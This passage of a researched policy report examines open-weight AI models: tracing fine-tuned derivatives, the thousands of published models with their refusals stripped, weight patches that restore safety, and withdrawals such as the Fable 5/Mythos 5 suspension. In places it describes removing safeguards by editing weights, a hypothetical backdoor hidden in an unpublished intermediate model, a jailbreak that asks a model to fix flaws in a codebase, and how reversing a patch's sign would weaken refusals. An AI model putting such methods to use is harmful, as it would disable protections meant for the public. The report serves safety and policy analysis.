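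The most downloaded models are also seldom the most dangerous. Many of them are older models that classify text or images. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. A model capable of helping with a serious cyberattack would probably have more than 100 billion weights, so a plan that started with the most downloaded models could miss it.

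Interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's March report. If testers find a fault three months after release, the developer can still repair the popular repositories, but many of the people who wanted the model will already have the faulty files.

### Working out an undeclared parent

If a publisher doesn't name a model's parent, comparing its weights with those of other models may reveal it. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. A weight of 0.412 in the original might be 0.413 in a fine-tune and −0.150 in a separately trained model. Across billions of weights, such closeness is very unlikely to be chance.

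Similarity between two models' weights doesn't show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, MoTHer, that links the models with the most similar weights and then estimates which came first from how many extreme values the weights contain.

In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether one particular model is the child of another. They write θ<sub>P</sub> for the parent's weights, θ<sub>C</sub> for those of the suspected child and θ<sub>0</sub> for the parent's weights before it was trained. From these they build a third model with the weights

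θ<sub>Δ</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub> + θ<sub>P</sub> − θ<sub>C</sub>

The third model represents what changed between parent and child. Shang and colleagues run all three models on the same inputs and convert the responses into lists of numbers. If the suspect was fine-tuned from the parent, the parent's numbers should roughly equal the child's plus the third model's, because the parent's knowledge either remains in the child or is lost in fine-tuning.

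Shang and colleagues report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models, even when someone had deleted some of the weights or fine-tuned repeatedly to hide a model's origin. Their theorem states that any model derived from the parent must pass the test, but it doesn't rule out that an unrelated model could pass too. The test requires the weights of both models and the parent's starting values. They imagine a trusted authority obtaining the suspect's weights through a legal complaint, which would be a slow way to look for thousands of holders.

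Ogawa and colleagues' method requires less access, using only the probabilities that a model assigns to given text, which some online services return. Fine-tuning a model makes it better at predicting the examples used, and models later fine-tuned from it keep most of that improvement. The invented scores below are average log-probabilities, and a score closer to zero means a better prediction.

| Model | Maths examples | French examples |
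|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| A | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| B | −1.3 | −1.1 |

Both scores rise from the original to B, by 0.7 and 0.9, so B has probably been through two rounds of fine-tuning. From A to B, French rises by 0.9 while maths hardly changes, as expected if somebody fine-tuned the original on maths to make A and then fine-tuned A on French to make B. If A came from B instead, the French score would have fallen by 0.9, which is unlikely. The method scores every possible parent-child pair in this way and then finds the tree with the highest total.

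Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees they had made from three base models and seven training tasks. When they used the actual training examples as the test text, the method identified 74 per cent of parents correctly. In a tree of seven models, that is an average of between four and five of the six parents, compared with one by guessing.

Those conditions were favourable. The method requires knowing which model is the original and which tasks people used for fine-tuning, and Ogawa and colleagues kept the training settings the same throughout each tree. It can't handle merges, which have more than one parent. It also assumes that no intermediate model is missing, which is seldom safe to assume on a public site.

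Suppose a company privately fine-tunes an open model, and the training data introduces a hidden backdoor. The company then makes two further versions from this model and publishes only those. The method can't choose the unpublished model as a parent, so it may attach both versions directly to the original. An investigator who found the backdoor in one version would check the original, find nothing, and perhaps never check the other version.

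A developer doesn't always need the whole tree. If Alibaba wants to know whether a model came from Qwen, it already knows that Qwen came first, so a simple test of whether the two are related may be enough. The full tree matters more when the fault first appeared in an intermediate model. Hidden marks in the weights are an unreliable substitute because, as Shang and colleagues warn, fine-tuning or deleting weights can damage them.

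None of these methods can find a copy that its holder keeps private. A hospital can download a model once, fine-tune it on patient records and install the result on 500 computers, but the public record will show a single download. Ogawa and colleagues' method could test the hospital's version only if someone knew it existed and the hospital let them query it. Nobody has a good estimate of how many private derivatives there are, so the share of all derivatives that anyone can trace is also unknown.

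### Models advertised as having no safeguards

Some publishers advertise that they have removed a model's safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. That was about one in every 450 models on the site.

Other counts differ because people searched for different things. In late 2025, Casper searched the site for two common terms for such models and found about 7,000. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from the end of May 2026, reports over 6,000 models made with a single technique that edits the weights to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. That tenfold rise shows the trend better than the apparent fall from Casper's 7,000 to Transformer's 6,500, because those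 two searches used different terms.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, searched more widely and found 11,598 models it classed as uncensored. The researchers checked a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all of them were, so probably less than about 3.5 per cent of the list was wrongly included by the study's own definition. That definition seems broad, because the most downloaded model the study mentions, with over 19 million downloads, is a developer's original pre-trained model, which never had refusal training to remove.

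Publishers write their own tags and may exaggerate. One publisher tested its stripped model and told users that it still refused 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Each repository also counts as a separate model, so a stripped model that someone republishes in five compressed formats can appear five times.

The tag also doesn't prove that anyone built the model to do harm. Stokel-Walker points out that removing safeguards is not the same as designing a model for cyberattacks, although some publishers openly advertise theirs for that purpose. NPR mentions legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

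These uncensored models are often easier to trace than ordinary derivatives. Most of Stokel-Walker's examples include the original model's name in their own, probably because users want to know what they are getting. But a criminal group that strips a model's safeguards for its own use has no reason to advertise it. A company that weakens a safeguard by accident doesn't know it has done so, so a search for uncensored models won't find its version.

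## Whether a fix to the original model can reach its derivatives

Suppose a developer fixes its model and finds a clinic running a fine-tuned version of the faulty release. The clinic wants the fix, but installing the corrected model would discard its fine-tuning. It can instead repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, attach its adapter to that model if it used one, put a filter around its current copy, or add the difference between the developer's old and new weights to its own.

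### Repeating or reusing the fine-tuning

Repeating the fine-tuning is the most dependable choice, because the new derivative starts from weights without the fault. But the clinic needs its old training data and settings to do this, and someone who downloaded a derivative from a stranger won't have them. A rerun also takes hours, while a direct change to the weights takes seconds, according to *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for comparing repairs. If the fix concerns refusals, a plain rerun may weaken them again, just as the first fine-tuning did.

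A clinic that kept its fine-tuning as a separate adapter can attach the same file to the corrected model. Each adapted weight matrix then changes from W + BA to W′ + BA, where W is the original matrix, W′ is its corrected version, and BA is the adapter's update. This needs no data and almost no time. But training fitted B and A to W, so they may work less well with W′.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested the same kind of reuse with differences between full sets of weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on three languages, subtracted its weights from before the fine-tuning, and added the result to Llama 3.1. On a knowledge test in Turkish, Llama 3.1 rose from 27.7 to 43.2 per cent, the same score as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. In Malagasy it rose from 27.6 to 32.3 per cent. In Sinhala it fell from 33.0 to 32.3 per cent,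 but Llama 3.1 already scored higher than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 in that language. These tests measured ability, so they don't show whether the newer model's safety training survived the addition.

A filter is separate from a model's weights, so the same filter can work with every derivative, however much someone has altered it. Filters suit faults that are easy to recognise in the text, such as instructions for making a weapon. To catch a dose given in milligrams that should be in micrograms, a filter would need the medical knowledge expected of the model itself.

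The learned prefix that Arif and colleagues propose also sits outside the weights. It cut toxicity in Llama 2 by 69 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for an adapter with about 200 times as many parameters. But a model in use for years will need several fixes, and the prefixes combined badly. With the toxicity prefix alone, the rate of toxic output was 43 per cent. When the researchers averaged that prefix with another for gender bias, the rate returned to 100 per cent, the same as with no patch. Training one prefix on both problems in turn, while repeating examples of the first, gave a rate of 58 per cent. The researchers trained each prefix for one model, and it is not yet known whether a prefix made for an original works on its derivatives.

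### Adding the fix as a difference between weights

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that adding or subtracting differences between weights could give a model a new skill or remove a behaviour such as toxic language. Applied to a correction, the rule is:

repaired derivative = derivative + s × (corrected original − old original)

The number s sets the strength of the fix. At s = 1, the clinic adds exactly the change the developer made. The result then equals corrected original + (derivative − old original), so moving the fix to the derivative gives the same weights as moving the fine-tuning to the corrected model. Reattaching an adapter is the same sum, so Lin and colleagues' language results are evidence for all three methods.

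The invented example below has three weights, A, B and C. Suppose the fault disappears once C falls below 0.70.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old original | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Corrected original | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Difference | 0 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Clinic's derivative | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.85 |
| Clinic's derivative, repaired with s = 1 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| Law firm's derivative | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
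| Law firm's derivative, repaired with s = 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Law firm's derivative, repaired with s = 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The clinic's fine-tuning mostly changed A, which the fix doesn't touch. After the fix, C is 0.65, the fault is gone and the clinic keeps its own value for A. The law firm's fine-tuning happened to raise C by 0.20, which cancels the fix and leaves C at 0.80, the old faulty value. Doubling the strength of the fix lowers C to 0.60, but it also moves B twice as far as the developer tested, which may damage something else.

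Real faults involve many weights, so nobody can read the cancellation off a table. According to *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), safety and skill don't depend on neatly separate parts of a model, so raising s to strengthen the fix is likely to reduce the derivative's skill. Several methods try to limit this loss. *LSSF* (2026) adds only the main components of the difference, and *EnchTable* (2025) scales the difference to interfere less with what the derivative has learned.

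### Distant, merged and compressed derivatives

The subtraction pairs weights by position, so the models must have the same architecture, including the number and sizes of their layers. A difference computed for a model with 70 billion weights cannot be applied to the 8-billion version.

The weights must also be close, so the difference won't work on a model trained separately from scratch. Lin and colleagues tested how close they must be with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published copies saved during pre-training. They fine-tuned five of these copies on maths and added each resulting difference in weights to the other copies. The last copy scored 65.5 per cent on school maths with nothing added. It scored 77.1 per cent with the difference from the copy nearest to it, slightly better than the 75.5 per cent from fine-tuning it directly, but only 19.6 per cent with the difference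 from the earliest copy.

Someone who still has the training data can recover from such a failure. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned that damaged model on the maths examples, it reached 78.6 per cent.

A developer that wants its fixes to reach derivatives should publish small corrections to the old version as well as new versions, because a correction made by training the released weights a little further is likely to transfer much better than a new release trained from scratch. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes a way to carry fine-tuning over to a new release without data or retraining. If the two releases have different numbers of layers, it suggests removing layers from the larger model or repeating the last block of the smaller one.

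Merging complicates the choice of s. Suppose one parent of a merge has a faulty weight of 0.80 and the same weight is 0.40 in the other, so the merged model has their average, 0.60. The first parent's developer then corrects the faulty weight to 0.60. Merging the parents again would give 0.50, so the merged model needs a change of −0.10, half the published difference. If both parents inherited the fault from a common ancestor, the merged model needs the whole difference. Whoever installs the fix has to know how the parents were merged and where the fault began.

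Compression can erase a small fix. Suppose a compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1, so a weight of 0.43 becomes 0.4. Adding a fix of 0.03 to the compressed weight gives 0.43, which rounds back to 0.4. Adding it to the full-precision weight instead gives 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. The holder should therefore repair the full-size derivative and compress it again, or keep the fix in a separate file at higher precision. A prefix avoids the problem, and the prefixes that Arif and colleagues trained to restore refusals worked on three models compressed to 4 bits.

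### How much safety the patches restore and what they cost

Nearly all the published experiments concern refusals and harmful output. Correcting a medical fact would use the same arithmetic, but it might fail where restoring refusals succeeds, because refusals are unusually easy to disturb and restore.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied the formula to versions of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. They had no corrected release, so they trained the safe model to answer 100 harmful questions and subtracted the resulting unsafe weights from the safe ones. Their method, RESTA, adds this difference at s = 0.5.

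In models fine-tuned with adapters, the patch cut harmful answers from an average of 33.6 to 13.2 per cent, and performance on the fine-tuned tasks fell by 2.41 per cent of its former level. In fully fine-tuned models, it cut harmful answers from 22.2 to 4.7 per cent, and task performance fell by 0.47 per cent. The original Llama 2 gave harmful answers only 2.2 per cent of the time, so neither repair was complete. The patch was also less effective in other languages, and the patched adapter models still gave harmful answers to 27 per cent of Vietnamese questions.

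Those models had lost their safeguards by accident. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tried RESTA on a model that somebody had deliberately trained on harmful answers, and on another trained to summarise conversations. They used the same strength for both, as a service with many customers might. Raising the strength increased the first model's safe answers from 10.5 to 74.4 per cent, but reduced the second model's accuracy from 50.4 to 6.3 per cent. At the higher strength, about a quarter of the first model's answers were still unsafe, and the second model was too inaccurate to be useful.

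Even for a single derivative, a stronger patch can make the model less safe. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The share of harmful requests it refused, on a standard test set, fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent. A full-strength patch then lowered refusals to 13.5 per cent and cut the score on medical exam questions from about 51 to 21 per cent. At s = 0.2, the same kind of patch raised refusals to 72 per cent and left the medical score almost unchanged, at 50 per cent. A clinic that installed the full-strength patch without testing it would have made its model less safe and less accurate on medical questions.

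Seth and colleagues also ran the closest test to a real correction. They gave the original chat models more safety training, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and added the difference to derivatives. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning from the original models, without the extra safety training, using a method that protects refusals during training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused, averaged over seven tests.

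| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | Derivative | Weight patch | Protected rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), maths | 80% | 78% | 97% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), law | 80% | 52% | 73% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), code | 80% | 51% | 71% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), code | 78% | 14% | 68% | 89% |

The patch was enough for the derivative that had barely changed. For the other three, it recovered much of the drop in refusal rate, while repeating the fine-tuning raised the rate above the original model's. These are single runs, and a higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement, because a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Still, a holder with the training data and a few hours to spare seems to do better by repeating the fine-tuning.

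General tests can also miss the fault that matters to a particular holder. In another of Seth and colleagues' cases, a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions lost only 4 points on general refusals but no longer refused any requests for unfair lending. A repair to the weights raised its general refusals above their original level, but raised refusals of the lending requests only from 0 to 4.2 per cent, about half the already low rate before fine-tuning.

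All these researchers made their own derivatives. *Safety Direction Adapter* reports tests on derivatives that other people had published on Hugging Face, which is much closer to the task a developer faces. To make the patch, its researchers average the original chat model's internal states separately over harmful and harmless requests and take the difference to get a direction v. They then add λv(vᵀW) to each selected weight matrix W. This strengthens the part of the layer's output that lies along v, by 20 per cent when λ = 0.2. The same small file can patch every derivative of that model.

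Eight relatives of a Llama chat model with 1 billion weights scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model. The patch raised their average by 8.5 points, and RESTA raised it by 5.9. But the patch made three of the eight models worse overall when the scores included needless refusals and general ability. For one of the three, recomputing the direction with a different set of harmless requests turned an overall loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. A developer that publishes one patch for everyone can't make that adjustment for each derivative.

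The repair had worse side effects on larger models. On four derivatives of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, safety rose by 5.6 points, but the score for accepting harmless requests fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. The size of all these gains is uncertain because all three AI judges agreed on only 22 per cent of the answers. For the smaller models, relying on only one of the judges could turn a safety gain into a loss.

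Publishing such a patch is also risky because anyone can reverse its sign and use it to weaken refusals. The researchers therefore recommend reviewing patches for misuse and then releasing them in stages, which would delay delivery to the clinic too. The added danger is probably small for models whose refusals people already know how to remove.

### Whether holders install fixes

Installing a weight patch takes seconds, but a careful holder then has to find out what else it changed. The clinic in the medical example would need to test refusals, needless refusals and its own medical tasks, perhaps at several patch strengths, and repeat the tests for the next fix. A small organisation with one part-time engineer therefore has good reason to put off any correction that isn't urgent.

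There is very little data on how many holders of a model install corrections to its behaviour. The closest evidence is Nguyen, Le and Babar's finding that few models derived from a flagged classifier had been switched to a safer file format. That change didn't affect the model's outputs, so it should have been easier for holders to accept than new weights.

There are better figures for ordinary software. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many Java programs use to record events. Two years later Veracode, a company that scans software for faults, reported that about 38 per cent of applications using Log4j still ran a version with known flaws, though only about 3 per cent ran one with Log4Shell itself. Most of the other vulnerable applications used an old branch of Log4j that its developers had stopped supporting in 2015.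 Worldwide headlines about Log4Shell got nearly everyone to act, but the older, less famous problem of unsupported versions remained common.

Models are harder to fix than Log4j in three ways. Everyone agreed that Log4Shell was a flaw, but some holders of a model will regard a change in what it refuses as damage. A new version of Log4j works in almost any program that used the old one, whereas a weight patch may work on one derivative and fail on another. Scanners can also identify an old copy of Log4j by its name and version, but they can't identify a renamed derivative this way. Models are easier to fix in one respect, because a clinic that runs its own model can replace the file itself, while Log4j is often built into other companies' products, whose customers must wait for each supplier to update it.

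The many-holders view depends on people adopting one another's repairs, and this evidence supports it mainly for severe, well-publicised faults. Holders would probably install routine fixes more often if the developer supplied a test with each patch, or if the busiest repackagers applied the patch before anyone downloaded the model. A licence could also require updates, though that may be hard to enforce.

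### Corrections on hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can change a filter in an afternoon for all customers, including those who have fine-tuned their own versions. The provider can also patch the fine-tuned versions themselves, which is what Li and colleagues designed TRACE to do.

The provider prepares one patch for each original model. To do this, it trains a copy of the model on a mixture of harmful answers and ordinary tasks, pausing after each step to train the patch to restore refusals without hurting performance on the ordinary tasks. This trains the patch to work on models with varying degrees of damage. The provider then adds the patch to every customer's model, which takes about half a second per model and requires no access to the customer's data.

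In tests on a Llama and a Qwen model, at least 94 per cent of answers to harmful requests were safe after the patch, and accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed within 1.7 percentage points of its previous level. Li and colleagues leave finer judgements about what a model should refuse, and attacks designed to defeat the patch, for later work. The same experiments cast doubt on the claim in *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) that brief training on a single safety example fully restores a model's safeguards. Li and colleagues tried that method on six models they had trained only on harmful answers. Afterwards, one model's answers were all safe, but on the other five the share of safe answers ranged from 2 to 67 per cent.

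TRACE needs only the weights, so a developer could offer the same kind of patch to people who run open models themselves. Li and colleagues assume that the provider keeps both the weights and the patch private. With open weights, every holder would have to choose to install the patch.

Customers of a hosted service have no such choice, and a bad patch would reach all of them at once. SafeDelta, one of the older methods that Li and colleagues tested, made a customer's model safe but reduced its accuracy on school maths from 40 to 2 per cent. That customer's training data contained harmful examples as well as maths, so some loss may have been acceptable. But a provider that applied the method to everyone could ruin a customer's product without knowing what the customer used the model for.

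A provider can also retire the original, and every version built on it stops working. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its early GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, along with the versions that customers had fine-tuned. Customers who wanted to continue had six months to fine-tune and test a replacement built on a newer model. OpenAI was clearing away old technology, but a provider could use the same power to withdraw a model with a dangerous fault. A clinic running a fine-tuned open model on its own computers would have kept it after such a shutdown, along with any faults that came with it.

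## Whether a released model can be withdrawn

OpenAI gave customers six months' notice before shutting down GPT-3. In June 2026, after a US government order, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models within hours. Nobody has managed to withdraw a model whose weights were already public. Developers and hosting sites have deleted files, but other people's copies have stayed available.

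### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

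A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal checks on nationality.

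The government didn't explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that consisted largely of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it. The company replied that these flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

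Anthropic could also bring the models back in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed off. Four days later the government lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

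The withdrawal stopped customers from using the model because none of them had a copy. Whether it reduced any danger is less clear, because attackers could get the same help from other models if Anthropic was right about them. Defenders certainly lost something. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, and Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said the halt would cut short an early period of experiments in computer security.

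Supporters of open weights saw the episode as confirming their fears about depending on a host. The developer's announcement *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone* called the restriction deeply regrettable and said that advanced AI should not be a privilege "subject to revocation at any moment". A week after the order, Lambert and Xu described open models as the only counterweight for startups, universities and businesses that want an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI.

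Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that export bans on closed models can't keep dangerous abilities from criminals, because open models are already good enough for much ordinary hacking. He wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. His argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary one, which could give defenders some time if they kept access to the closed model. The June order cut off defenders' access too, at least for the first two weeks.

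### Released models that stayed in circulation

The table compares the June order with four cases involving open-weight models.

| Model and date | Who acted | What became unavailable | What stayed in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US Commerce Department, through Anthropic | Both models, for all customers | No customer copies, but other companies' models |
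| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | The Microsoft team that made it | The official files | Other people's copies and compressed versions |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Runway | The official files | A mirror on the same site and many derivatives |
| Gemma, November 2025 | Google | The model on one Google website | The weights, and access through an API |
| A GLM-5.3 derivative, October 2026 | Hugging Face | One set of files | Similar derivatives, some from the same publisher |

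A Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, in April 2024. The team took the files down within about a day and apologised, saying it had forgotten to test the models for toxic output, which Microsoft required before release. It promised to put them back after the test. Other people had already copied the models, compressed them and reposted them, as the Apache 2.0 licence allowed. Several commercial services later offered the largest version to customers. The team doesn't seem to have restored the official release.

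Microsoft acted about as quickly as a developer could hope to. But without the missing test, no one knew whether WizardLM-2 had a serious fault, so even careful people with a copy had little reason to delete it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, had been public for much longer when it was withdrawn. Runway, an AI video company, published it in October 2022 and deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's address stopped working until someone changed the address. Volunteers posted a copy on Hugging Face under almost the same name, with a note that they had no connection to Runway.

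The Stanford Internet Observatory had given a serious reason to withdraw that model. In December 2023 it reported finding more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection from which the model's training images came. It recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless safeguards had been added. Runway never said whether this was why it deleted the files. Despite the report, the mirror stayed on the largest site for sharing models.

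A developer might reach careful holders by replacing a model's files at the same address instead of deleting them. Many programs download a model by name whenever someone installs them on a new machine, so their users would get the corrected model without the developer having to find them. Anyone whose code specifies an exact version would still get the old model.

Google made a narrower withdrawal after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained in the autumn of 2025 that Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models, had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, and said it had never meant the model for factual questions from the public. Developers could still download the weights. The removal kept casual users away from a model unsuitable for them, which was probably Google's main aim, but the fault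 remained in every copy.

### What hosting platforms can remove

Hugging Face can remove files against their publisher's wishes. Its content policy, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, provides for immediate action against content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas also lists penalties, including removing or disabling the content and suspending or closing the account. A publisher who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

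In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised as stripped of its refusals for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions, and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, another leading Chinese model. A different publisher's GLM-5.3 derivative, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, also remained available. Its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types).

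Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others. The word "designed" in its policy may make the rule harder to apply. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". On that view, a stripped model isn't designed for anything in particular, and a publisher could avoid the rule by leaving hacking out of the name. But this doesn't explain why models openly advertised for attacks were still on the site.

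According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, someone who reports a set of files chooses a reason and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. This lets other users read about an accidental fault in a model, but a public report on a model for writing ransomware may also help people find it.

Even when a violation is obvious, a file can spread widely before a moderator removes it. CyberMaterial reported that a program for stealing information from Windows computers, disguised as a privacy tool, had about 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face took it down. For a while it was the top trending project on the site. The download count doesn't show how many people ran the program. Malware is an easier case than a language model, because hardly anyone would argue that it should stay.

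When one site bans a model, users can also upload it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from the companies that handled its payments. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of these models that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. A year later a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, and seven would undress a woman in a photograph when given a plain request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

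Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, nevertheless sees value in removal. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that making the result available to everyone is different.

Police operations against cybercrime suggest what repeated removal can do. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the services that criminals use to spread malware. One service that police disrupted in May 2024 was back by October, and another returned within three months. Still, criminals had to spend time rebuilding their tools and became more suspicious of one another. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn. Regular removals might similarly make stripped models harder to find and trust. But malware services need servers, which police can seize, whereas a downloaded model keeps working after its distributor has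 gone.

In September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, including payments to keep its staff. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to Channelchek's *Nvidia Just Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever*. Hugging Face was therefore still independent when it removed the GLM-5.3 derivative. NVIDIA has promised to keep the site open to models from every builder and to help with safety and model testing, but it did not specify in its announcement what it would remove.

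NVIDIA has a reason to keep open models available, because they increase demand for its chips. But it also needs governments' permission to sell those chips abroad, so it might obey a request to remove a model more quickly than a small company would. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, the risks NVIDIA identified in the deal include government restrictions on open-source AI and on models from China.

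### Licences that reserve a right to correct

Some developers wrote the power to correct a model into its licence. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which allows free use except for a list of forbidden purposes. One clause lets the licensor restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and update the model electronically. Users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

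Google put similar conditions into its first Gemma terms in February 2024. It reserved the right to restrict, remotely if necessary, any use that it reasonably believed violated the agreement. It also required users to make reasonable efforts to keep up with new versions, though it later dropped this requirement. If a user broke the terms, Google could end the agreement, and the user then had to delete Gemma and everything derived from it.

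These clauses contain most of the terms a recall needs, but the usual programs for running an open-weight model load a file from a disk without checking for permission. To restrict a copy remotely, a developer would have to supply software that checks in with a server, and holders could run the same weights with other software. Such a clause is easier to enforce against a company that offers the model to the public, because the developer can identify and contact the company.

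The duty to update is also hard to apply when a new version is worse for the user. In November 2022 Stability AI, which had helped develop the earlier versions, released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on images filtered to remove nudity. Many users disliked the results and stayed with 1.5. It would have been hard to argue in court that reasonable efforts required artists to switch to a model that made worse pictures of people, especially when it came from a different company than the one that released 1.5.

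There is no well-known case of a developer using either licence to force an update or shut down a copy remotely. The closest example is Meta's attempt to contain LLaMA, its first major language model, in 2023. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them as a torrent, a file that people download from one another rather than from a central site. Meta sent copyright notices to sites such as GitHub, where a programmer had posted a tool for downloading the weights. Some public links were removed as a result, but the torrent kept circulating.

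Copyright may be a weak basis for a recall. American courts have not settled whether anyone can own the copyright in model weights, which a program calculates. A licence can still bind people as a contract, but someone who gets a derivative from a third party may never have agreed to the original terms, especially if the third party replaced them with more permissive ones.

American developers are now giving up these powers anyway. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, report that Google and Meta have both switched to Apache 2.0, which Google uses for Gemma 4. The copyright permission in that licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so Google has given up a power it had apparently never used. It can still stop publishing Gemma 4 or offer a better version, but it can't cancel the rights of a clinic that keeps to the licence's few conditions, such as passing on a copy of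 the licence with the model. This gives the clinic the stability it wanted.

The leading Chinese developers are moving the other way. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. The new licence requires a company that offers models as a service to pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $10 billion in 12 months. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence doesn't define "affiliates". The condition could give Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, through which many people might use the model. It doesn't apply to a hospital with its own copy or to a criminal, who would ignore it anyway.

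### Legal powers to order a withdrawal

The European Union has the most explicit law on withdrawing a released model. Article 93 of its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which others can build into products. It lets the European Commission request, where necessary and appropriate, that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

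Before the Commission orders a recall, its AI Office can open a formal discussion with the provider. If an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), the Commission can ask the provider to reduce it. If the provider offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

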